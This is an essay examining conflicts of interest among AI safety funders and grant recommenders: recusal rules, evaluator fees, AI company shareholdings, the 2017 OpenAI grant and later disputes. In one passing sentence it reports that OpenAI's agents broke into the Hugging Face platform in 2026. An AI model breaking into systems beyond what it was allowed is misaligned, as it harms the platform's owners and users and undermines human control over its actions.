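| Coefficient Giving | The investigator reports the tie internally and the legal team reviews it | A manager and any other approvers |
| EA Funds (later working policy) | The manager steps aside by default but can give information | The other managers |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (2021) | Colleagues vote on the conflict; the recommender can answer questions but not give money | The funder |
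| Manifund | Regrantors have made grants with a conflict note attached | Manifund, which reviews grants before paying them |
| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators can recommend any organisation | Each funder, for their own money |
| National Institutes of Health (in the years Li studied) | Co-authors, advisers and colleagues could not discuss the application or vote on it | The rest of the committee and the agency |

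The NIH went further than most AI safety funders by keeping reviewers with conflicts of interest out of the discussion as well as the vote. It could do this because its committees were large enough that several other members would usually know the subject. A three-member Survival and Flourishing Fund track has only two other members when one steps aside, and a Manifund regrantor acting alone has none.

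Lightcone Commons relies on funders' judgment instead of a recusal rule. Its evaluators can recommend any organisation, which, taken literally, includes their own employers. This fits Habryka's 2020 argument that recusal is a poor tool and openness works better. According to *Lightcone Commons*, funders can restrict which kinds of organisations they fund, so a funder could presumably refuse to fund an evaluator's employer while following the rest of that evaluator's advice.

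This may serve a careful funder well, since the funder keeps the evaluator's knowledge and can decide how much to trust it. But a busy funder may not take the time to check who works where. The platform could automatically mark each recommendation that goes to an evaluator's own organisation and show what the funder's grants would be without it. It already has software that recalculates the grants whenever somebody's preferences change.

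A Manifund regrantor who steps aside has no colleagues on a panel to take over. Unless another regrantor picks up the grant, it either goes ahead with a conflict or doesn't happen. This is a reason to accept a disclosure note instead of a recusal when the tie is mild, such as the collaboration between the AI Futures Project and Lightcone. It is a weak reason when the applicant is the regrantor's own employer, because other Manifund regrantors could review the application.

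### What it costs the applicant

Recusal also gives applicants an incentive to be close to recommenders, but not too close. After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz observed that applicants did best if insiders knew and trusted them without having a clear conflict of interest. Insiders tell applicants about funding rounds, and recommenders with little time will rely on people they know. In 2024, Mowshowitz had well over 100 charities to evaluate and felt most confident when someone he trusted was on the project or vouched for it. He tried to correct for the resulting bias against outsiders but doubted that he had done enough. A recusal rule for close friends doesn't address this bias, because acquaintances just outside the rule keep the full advantage.

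When a conflict of interest exceeds the limit, the applicant can lose a grant through no fault of their own. Scott Alexander gave complicated conflicts of interest as one reason for leaving some good ideas out of the 2025 ACX Grants. He didn't explain what made them complicated, and declining may well have been right. But somebody with a good project got no grant, and AI safety has few other funders to try. EA Funds' plan to pass such applications to another grantmaker would help, as long as the second grantmaker judges them without relying on the first one's opinion.

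## What money do recommenders stand to gain?

Recusal rules deal with ties to particular applicants, but recommenders can also earn fees from grantmaking or own shares in an AI company that some applicants want to restrain. An evaluator on Lightcone Commons who directs $3 million in grants earns $60,000. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, own shares worth about $140 billion and have said they will give most of them away. Fees give an evaluator little reason to prefer one grantee to another, but shares can give a much stronger reason.

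### A fee on every dollar moved

Under the terms in *Lightcone Commons*, evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%. Both fees come on top of the grants. If evaluators directed all of a $20 million round, they would share $400,000, the platform would take $600,000, and the funders would pay $21 million. A funder with $20 million in total could make about $19.05 million in grants. Funders who give large amounts pay lower rates, so the actual fees are probably somewhat smaller.

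At the full rate, an evaluator who directs $3 million earns $60,000. That works out to $1,200 an hour for 50 hours of work, around the minimum time Habryka suggests for a newcomer, or $300 an hour for 200 hours. An evaluator who directs $100,000 earns $2,000, and one whose recommendations no funder follows earns nothing.

An evaluator's fee therefore depends on how much money funders entrust to them, not on which groups they rank first, so it gives them no reason to favour a friend's project over a stranger's. An evaluator who sends $500,000 to their own employer earns a $10,000 fee, the same as for sending it anywhere else, but the employer receives $500,000, so the job is a far bigger conflict of interest than the fee.

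The fee can still distort advice in other ways. An evaluator who thinks only $1 million of the available projects are worth funding earns $20,000 for saying so, but could earn $60,000 in total by finding reasons to recommend another $2 million in projects. Funders can guard against this by deciding how far down an evaluator's list to fund. But Habryka advises evaluators to rank far more projects than their expected budget would cover, because funders share the cost of popular projects and so their money covers more of the list than expected. This advice is sensible, but it makes a padded list harder to spot.

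The fee also pays evaluators less per hour for small grants. One grant of $1 million and twenty grants of $50,000 both bring in $20,000, but the twenty take much more work to investigate. This is awkward because Habryka believes that many of the most effective grants are small. Evaluators can also save time by recommending a large group they already know.

Evaluators may also be tempted to please funders, since an evaluator who doubts a rich funder's favourite theory of AI risk might lose that funder's money and the fee that comes with it. But funders are more likely to follow evaluators who explain their reasoning and argue with colleagues in public, so the fee also gives evaluators a reason to do both.

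The platform has a similar interest on a larger scale. Four $20 million rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million at the full 3%, nearly twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Lightcone's own work in 2025. Much of this would pay for contracts, legal checks and sending out the money, so it isn't profit. But an evaluator who attracts $5 million brings the platform $150,000, which gives Habryka a reason to pick evaluators whom wealthy people already admire, whether or not they are the best judges available.

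### Would flat pay or volunteers be better?

The main alternatives are to pay every evaluator the same amount or to pay them nothing. The table compares both options with the 2% fee, using an invented flat payment of $15,000.

| Arrangement | Earned for directing $300,000 | Earned for directing $3 million | Main temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% fee | $6,000 | $60,000 | Pleasing funders and moving more money |
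| Flat payment | $15,000 | $15,000 | Doing just enough to be invited back |
| Volunteering | $0 | $0 | Using the influence for other ends |

Flat pay removes the reason to pad a list, but it also pays a careless evaluator as much as a careful one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects about 30 hours of work from its recommenders. Its 2026 round had more than 200 applications after an initial filter, which leaves about nine minutes for each. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz reports consistently spending more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and still feeling short of time. He notes that a recommender may allocate as much money in those hours as they will earn in their life. Some people clearly work hard for reasons other than money, but it would be unwise to design a system that depends on everyone doing so.

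Volunteers earn no fee for their recommendations, but their income often comes from a grantee, a funder or an AI company. An evaluator who directed $3 million on Lightcone Commons every quarter would earn $240,000 a year and could afford to give up a second job that created conflicts of interest. But few evaluators could count on that income, because funders can move their money to someone else each round.

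Organisations can also serve as evaluators and collect the 2% fee themselves. A research group could then earn money by advising on grants in the same round in which it applies for one. If a funder brings in an evaluator it already employs, the two can agree to waive the fee or pass it to the employer.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund's waiver covered

The Long-Term Future Fund's closure in 2026 shows how much of a conflict of interest can remain once fees are removed. Its managers stepped back for several reasons. Some had other work that seemed more valuable. The manager who announced the closure also wrote that the grants they had been most excited about often created the most legal risk for the fund's parent organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism. These included grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics.

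The managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining balance and planned to distribute it mainly through Lightcone Commons. The rest would be starting money for the new Transformative AI Fund. That fund's head could recommend how to use the larger share, but the old managers made the final decision. This arrangement respected donors who had trusted those managers, but it also sent most of the money to a platform run by one of them, Habryka.

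Lightcone waived both of its usual fees on the transfer of about $2 million. The platform's 3% fee would have been about $60,000, and the evaluators' 2% fee would have been about $40,000.

| Interest in the transfer | Did the waiver remove it? |
|---|---|
| Lightcone's fee on the fund's money | Yes |
| The evaluators' fee on the fund's money | Yes |
| Fees on money from other funders whom a bigger round attracts | No |
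| A larger pool of applicants for the platform | No |
| The managers' influence and reputation as evaluators | No |
| Possible grants to the managers' own organisations | No |

The platform's growth is probably the most valuable remaining interest. The fund's $2 million was roughly a tenth of the expected first round. It also counted towards the $10 million that other funders had to contribute before Jaan Tallinn would give $10 million himself. The other funders' contributions on the tentative list came to about $14.3 million, including $4 million from the two funds that Caleb Parikh runs. Without that $4 million, the total would have been $10.3 million, just above the required amount. At the full rates, Tallinn's $10 million would bring in $500,000 in fees, five times what Lightcone gave up.

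On those figures, the condition would have been met without the Long-Term Future Fund, so this doesn't show that the money was decisive. The platform also received almost all of the fund's applications, where applicants agreed to share them, so it didn't have to find those projects itself. Applicants gained too, because more funders could see their proposals.

Donors to the old fund seem to have got a fair price. They paid nothing for software and administration that other funders pay for, and people they had chosen to trust still oversaw the grants. But they would have reason to ask whether Habryka helped choose the platform, and whether the managers compared it with other ways of distributing the money.

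### How AI shares and jobs could affect advice

A recommender who owns shares in an AI company has a reason to prefer groups that help the company, such as those that research how to make its models safer, over groups that want to stop it building them. The larger the holding, the stronger this reason is. If a grant to a campaign group raised the chance of new laws halving the company's value by one in 10,000, the recommender's expected loss would be $50 for every $1 million of shares held.

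| Shareholder | Value of shares | Expected loss from the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender with a modest holding | $200,000 | $10 |
| Well-paid early employee | $10 million | $500 |
| Anthropic co-founder, if all seven hold equal stakes | $20 billion | $1 million |

A recommender with $200,000 in shares would be unlikely to change a recommendation to save $10. If the shares do affect their advice, the more likely cause is loyalty, or years of explaining to friends why the company is a good investment. For the largest shareholders, though, even a tiny change in the company's prospects is worth a lot of money.

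A job can matter more than a modest holding, because a recommender could lose their whole salary at once. An employee who publicly backs a campaign to shut down their employer may damage their career, and someone who hopes to work there may want to stay on good terms with the company. People do move between funders and companies. Carlsmith (2025) announced such a move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, after leading research on how the funder should think about transformative AI. Nothing suggests that the later job influenced that research, but a recommender who sees colleagues make the same move may reasonably consider it an option.

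Companies can also shape research by choosing what to fund. The ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that companies have an incentive to prefer safety measures that improve their finances. The ARM Fund raises money as an independent alternative, so it benefits if donors believe this. The argument is still plausible, because a company has much more use for research that makes its product more reliable than for research showing that the product shouldn't exist.

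Giving the shares to charity only partly removes the conflict. Someone who has pledged 80% of their stock still wants the price to stay high, because a fall would leave less for causes they care about. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who founded Coefficient Giving and invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That is a substantial safeguard against greed, but they still have an interest in having more to give away.

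### The money from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) described three main sources of charitable money.

| Source | Estimated value | When it could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $76 billion at about $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
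| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Mostly after a lockup of up to a year |

The co-founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and Anthropic described them in a filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. None of this money is reserved for AI safety, and estimates of the yearly increase in giving also cover all causes. Pollard cites a blogger's figure of at least $37 billion a year from the leading US AI companies. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects roughly $40 billion. Even a small share for AI safety would still change the field, since Coefficient Giving has directed only about $8 billion since 2014.

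Anthropic's donation match gives its employees extra influence. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. A longer-serving employee who gives $100,000 in stock sends $400,000 to charity, four times as much as an outsider who gives the same amount. If employees are even slightly less keen than outsiders on groups that oppose their company, the match will multiply the effect of that difference on funding.

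The new money also makes evaluators' fees less neutral. An evaluator who directed $100 million of AI employees' donations would earn $2 million at the full rate, or less with Lightcone's discounts for large funders. The fee wouldn't depend on which groups got the grants. But the evaluator would need AI company employees' trust to win that money, and someone who has spent years calling those companies reckless may find it difficult to gain. Some employees may want such a critic because they worry about their own bias.

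Even groups that investigate AI companies can come to depend on those companies' success. After its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside analysts. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming tied to their valuations. If so, a researcher who owns no AI shares could still lose their job when share prices fall.

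### Tallinn's policy of investing in AI to pay for safety

Tallinn has described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He gave three reasons for it in a public discussion: well-known AI founders can raise money without him, he gives more when he is richer, and his donations are needed more if AI advances quickly. He and Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first funding round.

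The last reason resembles insurance, in that AI shares would give a funder more money when it is needed most. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that a dollar for safety does twice as much good if progress is fast. AI shares would leave the funder with $150 million in the fast case and $50 million in the slow one, while ordinary shares would leave $100 million either way. If $1 million does one unit of good in the slow case, the AI shares would produce an average of 175 units and the ordinary shares 150.

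By this reasoning, such a funder also shouldn't mind supporting groups that want to slow AI down, because if the groups succeed, the funder's shares fall but the funder needs the money less. In practice, people rarely like losing money, and a funder who has planned next year's grants may find reasons to doubt a campaign that would leave less money for them.

A critic in the same discussion said that investing can also look like an endorsement and may make the investor more reluctant to speak out later. The critic suggested that investors publish their concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers thinking of working there could read them. Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a real concern. It had made him hesitate at the time, and he had discussed it with "nate & eliezer", presumably Soares and Yudkowsky of MIRI. But he didn't think the world would clearly have been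 better if he had declined.

Tallinn relies on recommenders, which partly separates his donations from his investments. Another forum participant accepted this as a reason to delegate but worried that the recommenders might favour the industry more than they realised.

### Is effective altruism too close to the industry?

Effective altruism, the movement behind much of this giving, tries to direct money to where it does the most good. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is now too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI take over the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The closeness to companies is a conflict of interest if it affects what people fund, but someone could be willing to let AI take over without owning any shares, and cutting financial ties wouldn't change that belief.

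Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) instead alleges that money for AI safety mostly supports the movement's own community of researchers and activists. Nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risks, mainly AI safety, compared with about $150 million for global health. These figures show the funder's priorities, but not whether its staff chose them to help their friends. The AI industry's fiercest opponents also have an interest in keeping the field well funded, because their salaries depend on donors continuing to worry about AI.

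Funders and company staff have answered similar charges in several ways. Tallinn says his investments let him give more. Berger says there is plenty of room for other organisations and doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. Having more funders would help if their interests differed, but it would help less if most of them had earned their money at the same company.

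Carlsmith tried to stay financially comfortable with leaving Anthropic or seeing its shares fall, but acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives remained. In the discussion under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why someone in such a role should accept shares at all. The reader thought that, as a basic precaution, people in that role should not stand to lose huge sums if their own work suggested that further training or release was unsafe.

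Another Anthropic employee wrote that owning shares didn't affect their decisions much, and that the good they could do with the money was worth the risk. They had considered irrevocably committing all of it to charity, mainly so that outsiders could see that at least one employee was free of this bias. The employee may be right about their own motives, but people can be influenced without noticing, and readers can't check whether that happened here.

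A recommender can follow the reader's suggestion more easily than an AI company employee, who may receive much of their salary in shares. The recommender could sell a modest holding and tell readers about it. If the financial incentive really is as small as $10 per grant, the recommender should lose little by selling, apart from any later rise in the share price.

### Do recommenders favour the industry's friends?

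The essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* explains how Anthropic's critics could miss out on donations without anyone intending it. The company's employees share colleagues, news sources, advisers and a financial interest, so their separate donations may favour the same kinds of groups. Groups whose work fits the company's plans would then grow faster than groups that want it to slow down, such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. A commenter added that Anthropic also hires people who already believe in its approach, so some of the agreement would exist before anyone received shares.

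The available examples are mixed. The Center for AI Safety received nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, published in the centre's own newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that the day before Anthropic's listing, the centre led a public statement accusing the company of taking severe risks, which more than 1,000 people have signed. Money from a funder with Anthropic ties didn't prevent the statement. A better test is whether the centre finds it harder to raise money from such funders afterwards.

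SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, issued three downgrades even though an early Anthropic investor is among its funders. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* still objects to the arrangement, arguing that a medical evaluator with similar ties would have to disclose them whatever its verdict. MIRI, another counterexample, campaigns for an international halt to work on superintelligence, and in 2025 a process that Tallinn funded recommended $1.6 million for it, mostly as a matching pledge.

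By early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, had stopped funding several kinds of organisation, including MIRI and LessWrong. An interest in Anthropic could explain why it dropped MIRI, but doesn't easily explain why it also withdrew from many Republican-leaning think tanks and from research on whether AI systems can have feelings. A change of strategy or a wish to avoid controversy would better explain all these decisions.

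The law also affects who gets money. US private foundations can't pay for political campaigns and face tight limits on supporting lobbying, so even a foundation with no AI shares would find it easier to fund a laboratory than a group lobbying for a ban. The same is true of employees who must give their pledged shares to ordinary charities. Donations would favour research over lobbying even if no donor cared about the share price.

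To separate financial interest from honest disagreement, a researcher could compare how a single recommender treats critics of different companies. These invented figures show the share of applications that four recommenders support.

| Recommender | Groups campaigning against company A | Groups campaigning against company B |
|---|---|---|
| No shares, open to campaigning | 30% | 30% |
| No shares, thinks campaigning backfires | 10% | 10% |
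| Owns shares in A, open to campaigning | 15% | 30% |
| No shares, thinks A is the safest company | 15% | 30% |

Someone who doubts that campaigns work will reject both kinds equally. A lower rate for company A's critics suggests that the recommender is protecting it, but the last two rows are identical. People who admire a company are more likely to buy its shares or work there, so financial interest and honest opinion often occur together. To separate them, the researcher would need to check whether a recommender's choices change after they buy or sell the shares.

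Nobody outside the funders could run this test properly today, because it requires a list of all applicants, including those rejected, and a record of each recommender's holdings. Even the published list of Tallinn's grants is incomplete. He has said that about half of his giving doesn't appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's page.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* makes predictions that outsiders could check by about 2031. If its theory is right, wealth from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. By its own account, the essay has no figures for the current shares of funding, so someone would have to establish those first. The second prediction could also come true because those groups were worse at fundraising or because donors thought their plans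 wouldn't work. Comparing how Anthropic employees and other donors treat the same groups would help distinguish these explanations.

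## Which ties have drawn public criticism, and what was the reply?

Critics have objected to personal ties for much longer than to money from AI companies, which is a fairly recent concern. Their best-known example is a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Donors also questioned how the Long-Term Future Fund handled applicants its managers knew. In 2023, people argued over funders whose staff date grantees. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own recommenders complained that insiders had captured a funding round. Most of these ties are well documented, but it is much less clear whether they changed any decisions.

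### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended giving OpenAI, then a young nonprofit lab, $10 million a year for three years, and that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. In two sentences near the end of the announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

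The disclosure is frank, but it leaves out who made the final decision and whether Karnofsky took part in it. It also appears far from the reasoning it bears on. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with labs that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI, and a reader can't tell whether they contributed to this particular judgment.

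There is a decent case for choosing OpenAI apart from the housemate ties. DeepMind already belonged to Google, so OpenAI was probably the only one of the two that could offer a donor a board seat. The size of the grant is harder to explain this way, since OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the whole partnership.

*Effective altruism is self-recommending* (Hoffman, 2017) called it worrying that the largest grant Open Philanthropy had made, apart from its support for GiveWell's top charities, went to an organisation where Karnofsky's housemate and future brother-in-law was a leading researcher. Hoffman added that nepotism was "not my central objection", since people with shared values often become close and the tie wouldn't have mattered if the grant had obviously been a good idea.

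Hoffman's main complaint was that Open Philanthropy was buying influence without a record of results to justify it. OpenAI's founders and other backers had committed $1 billion, so the lab hardly needed another $30 million. The grant made sense only if Karnofsky would steer OpenAI better than its founders, and Hoffman saw little evidence for that beyond donors' existing trust in Open Philanthropy. On this view, the tie further weakens the argument for the grant, because readers must trust the funder's judgment when they have most reason to doubt it.

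In another essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that the lab would speed up a race with DeepMind. Hoffman disclosed that Christiano was a former housemate, and praised Christiano's work while attacking his employer. Hoffman, who had criticised the grant, therefore had much the same sort of tie as its funder. Several commenters disputed the race argument, and one thought that DeepMind's victories at Go had done far more to spur competition in Asia.

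Open Philanthropy expected the size of its grant to OpenAI to surprise people. It explained in the announcement that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important if transformative AI came within 20 years, so the grant suited its hits-based approach. This explanation addresses the grant's size, but it would mainly persuade people who already trusted Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

A commenter replied later in the forum discussion *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*, after rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky. The commenter said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and pressed OpenAI's other leaders to think about them. The commenter also saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, and thought the company would more likely have had to raise money again sooner. This testimony is useful, but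 it relies partly on Karnofsky's own account.

A critic in that discussion answered that research on cutting-edge AI depends heavily on luck, so extra money buys extra attempts. The critic supposed that each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing something impressive. A $30 million grant would then give a lab with no other money a 26% chance of at least one success, but would raise the chance only from about 95% to 96% for a lab that could already pay for 300 attempts. The other commenter thought this was a bad analogy, because investors also pay for a good story and smaller milestones. Both were arguing about the grant's effects on OpenAI, and a well-meant grant from a funder with no ties could have had the same effects.

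Karnofsky left OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped launch Anthropic. His departure may be the clearest consequence of the tie, and it came after the grant that people usually criticise. Open Philanthropy had paid mostly for influence, and a family connection to a competitor made it hard for him to keep using that influence. The tie may not have reduced it much, since he has described the seat as lasting only a few years anyway.

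After OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, some critics called the grant an obvious mistake. They argued that the board hadn't been able to control the company and that the partnership had made OpenAI look safer than it was. Defenders replied that the grant was meant to gain influence, not to speed up research, and that forecasters had thought Altman might well stay out. A third view was that $30 million for a board seat had been reasonable and the mistake was losing the seat. Much of this is hindsight, but Hoffman's objections date from 2017 and so carry more weight than most.

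Five months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most relationship disclosures, though this one stayed online. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, now has some rules that are relevant to the criticisms. It generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead. Its legal team can also require an independent reviewer for a grant. Coefficient Giving doesn't connect either rule to OpenAI.

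### Grants to people the fund managers knew

Criticism of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019 was much milder. The fund mentioned some managers' ties to grantees in its published explanations of its grants, and a reader asked how the managers handled conflicts of interest when they discussed applications. Another reader had some tentative concerns after reading the recommendations, but neither reader accused anyone of favouritism.

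A manager replied that the fund kept a spreadsheet with a row for each application, where managers entered a vote and a suggested amount. Anyone with a possible conflict described it in a comment on that row, and colleagues could also comment if they suspected one. The other managers then decided whether the person should withdraw from the vote. How they usually handled a conflict depended on the type of tie.

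| Manager's tie to the applicant | What the fund usually did |
|---|---|
| Had worked together | Noted the tie and mentioned it in the published explanation; the manager still voted |
| Long-standing friendship | The same |
| Shared home | Hesitated to rely on that manager's opinion of the person, and sought outside feedback |
| Current or past partner | Expected the manager to stay out of the vote; the manager replying didn't think this had come up |
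| Quarrel or other personal conflict | Seldom mentioned it in public; the manager replying had flagged one |

The manager also mentioned that one colleague had started dating a potential grantee after the votes were final, but reported seeing no sign of undue influence. On a different grant, the manager who wrote the explanation had a tie to the grantee, and a second manager added a separate assessment.

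So far the group had always agreed with each manager's own view of whether to withdraw. That might mean that managers were honest about their conflicts, or that colleagues found it awkward to overrule them. Every manager could also veto any grant, which would help against a colleague who was too generous to a friend but wouldn't help an applicant whom one of the managers disliked.

The public explanations described a tie only if the conflicted manager's vote had affected the result. This saved space, but a donor who saw no disclosure couldn't tell whether the managers had no ties to the grantee or whether a friend had voted for a grant that would have passed anyway.

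The reader with tentative concerns said the reply helped in deciding how far to trust the fund, but wished the original announcement had included the information. The manager had left it out because the procedure was informal, and promised a firmer policy, probably by the next round. Habryka published the draft rules in February 2020. The polite question therefore seems to have led to more visible change than the angrier criticism of the OpenAI grant did, though the managers had already been discussing a policy and might have written one without the question.

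### Should a funder support an organisation where a partner works?

In early 2023, members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about how close grantmakers and grantees had become, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some pointed to particular couples. In a related discussion, one participant suggested deleting such a reference because it seemed unfair to publicise a relationship without the couple's consent when the funder hadn't required public disclosure.

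One person proposed that a funder should give nothing to an organisation that employed the partner of one of the funder's staff, even if the staff member had no part in the grant. They said other funders could step in if the work was good enough. Someone then checked guidance from the Carnegie and Gates foundations and the National Council of Nonprofits. All three required disclosure and sometimes recusal, but none banned such grants.

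Another participant explained why a ban would be hard to implement. Open Philanthropy had about 80 staff, and its grantees employed perhaps 10,000 people. Before hiring anyone, a small grantee would have to ask whether the candidate was involved with any of those 80, and if so, decide whether a good employee was worth losing most of its income. If ten of the 80 had partners at ten different grantees, a full ban would cut off funding to all ten groups, even if none of those staff worked on AI safety grants. A narrower ban might cover only the grantee's leaders and the funder's staff who handle or supervise the relevant grants.

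The person who had proposed the ban was persuaded to retract it, but still doubted that recusal was enough, because colleagues may find it hard to vote against someone's partner. Another suggestion, which addressed that worry better, was for the funder to send applications with strong conflicts to outside reviewers and keep the conflicted person's subordinates out of it too, so that nobody has to judge an application from their boss's family.

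It was hard to know what rules funders already had. Kaufman (2023), in *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, checked 11 organisations connected to effective altruism and asked them to publish their policies. Most of them work partly or wholly outside AI safety. Kaufman argued that publishing the policies lets people see what norms exist, gives other groups something to copy, and lets anyone worried about a situation check whether the organisation followed its own rules. He had ties of his own to declare. His wife worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, sat on GiveWell's board and had been president of Giving What We Can, and his employer had received money from Open Philanthropy.

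| Organisation | What Kaufman found on 9 February 2023 | What the discussion recorded later |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Charity Evaluators | Full policies | No change needed |
| GiveWell | A policy for board members and senior people, and a list of relationships | Policy and guidance on personal relationships at work, by 2 April 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | Its policy on relationship disclosures, but not the full conflict policy | A public summary, announced in April 2024 |
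| Rethink Priorities | Policies available on request | Board and staff policies published the same day |
| Charity Entrepreneurship | None | Promised a policy by the end of February and shared it on 10 March |
| EA Funds | An early draft, and a test version shared in a comment | Nothing new |
| Giving What We Can | A list of its main potential conflicts, but no policy | Nothing new |
| EA Foundation | A policy available on request | Nothing new |
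| Centre for Effective Altruism | A mention of a written policy | Nothing new |
| Effective Ventures Foundation | A mention in a US tax filing | Nothing new |
| Founders Pledge | None | Nothing new |

Four of the ten organisations without full public policies published more, though Kaufman's request may not have caused all of it. Only Charity Entrepreneurship promised a date in the discussion, and it published ten days late, after someone had asked about the delay. Groups with nothing new in the last column may have published their rules elsewhere.

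Kaufman noted that the Rethink Priorities board policy seemed to cover only financial conflicts, and that its staff policy didn't make clear when two employees who started dating would have to disclose it. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities replied that a separate policy covered relationships and required employees to disclose any with people who held power over the organisation, such as someone at a grantmaker. Kaufman asked whether Rethink Priorities could publish that policy too, but got no answer in the discussion.

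A rule like this is useful because it works from the grantee's side. If a grantmaker forgets to declare a relationship, or decides it isn't serious enough, the partner's employer may still hear of it and can tell the funder. Each organisation's list will be incomplete, but the two can catch more relationships by comparing lists.

Wildeford also warned that a policy does little good if staff don't understand it or nobody enforces it, and expected most of the value to come from noticing and handling conflicts. A former civil servant who had dealt with freedom of information requests worried that demands for transparency could create busywork. Someone else replied that posting a policy every few years wasn't much to ask. That seems right, since most of these policies already existed and they contain no private details.

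### Capture at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

After serving as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, Mowshowitz wrote that the round, which allocated $9.6 million, had been "largely captured by the EA ecosystem", meaning the network around effective altruism. The fund had no formal link to the movement, and Mowshowitz didn't count himself a member, though he had many friends who were. Most of the money went to groups with effective altruism branding in their application titles, and he counted Lightcone among them.

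Three recommenders, Mowshowitz, Oliver Habryka and Beth Barnes, had made their names public. The recusal rule already kept them from funding their own groups. Mowshowitz praised his colleagues' effort and honesty and didn't accuse them of doing favours, but he argued that nearly all of them thought in the movement's terms, so its reputations, relationships and ideas about what counts as useful work shaped their choices. One other recommender shared many of his concerns, but Mowshowitz felt that the two of them had mostly failed to convey those concerns to the others.

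He also described how this could happen without any bias towards friends. The round had more money than good, recognisable projects to spend it on, and any recommender given the entire budget would have returned a substantial part of it. Applicants therefore had to pass a series of checks rather than outcompete everyone else, and some of those checks favoured people the recommenders already knew.

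Mowshowitz's account is stronger evidence than an outsider's suspicion because he watched the decisions being made. But the share of money going to branded groups doesn't show much without the mix of applicants, which he didn't report. He noted that organisations generally applied too rarely, which may have been especially true of outsiders.

The fund's response can be seen mainly in its actions. It brought Mowshowitz back for three more rounds, so he didn't lose his place for criticising the process. By 2024 it had also divided recommenders into tracks, which gave groups more than one panel to convince. It is unclear whether his criticism prompted that change.

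An earlier worry about the fund rested partly on a mistake. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports research on catastrophic risks, received a lot of money through the fund's rounds. An annual review of AI safety groups wrongly described the fund's advisers as the people who made up BERI's board, which would have meant that BERI's entire board was advising a fund that paid BERI.

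A BERI employee who also sat on its board corrected the reviewer's description. Only one of the fund's two advisers was still on BERI's three-person board, as the other had left it earlier that year. The employee had never taken part in the fund's evaluations, and said that doing so would be a major conflict of interest. The reviewer accepted that the description was out of date and fixed it.

The correction reduced the tie, but one person still advised the funder and sat on the grantee's board. The exchange doesn't record whether that adviser stepped aside from decisions about BERI. Public information about such ties can easily go out of date. A page listing the fund's advisers, their other posts and the date of the last update would have prevented the error.

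### Where the evidence shows an effect

The disputes differ in how much anyone has shown.

| Dispute | Evidence of a tie | Evidence that it affected the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grant, 2017 | The funder published it | None; the family tie later contributed to Karnofsky's leaving the board |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2019 | The managers published ties for some grants | None |
| Partners at grantees, 2023 | Commenters pointed to couples | None |
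| Kaufman's survey, 2023 | None; it examined policies | None |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2021 | A recommender described shared beliefs and relationships | That recommender's account, without figures on rejected applicants |
| The fund's link to BERI | One shared adviser and board member, after the correction | None |

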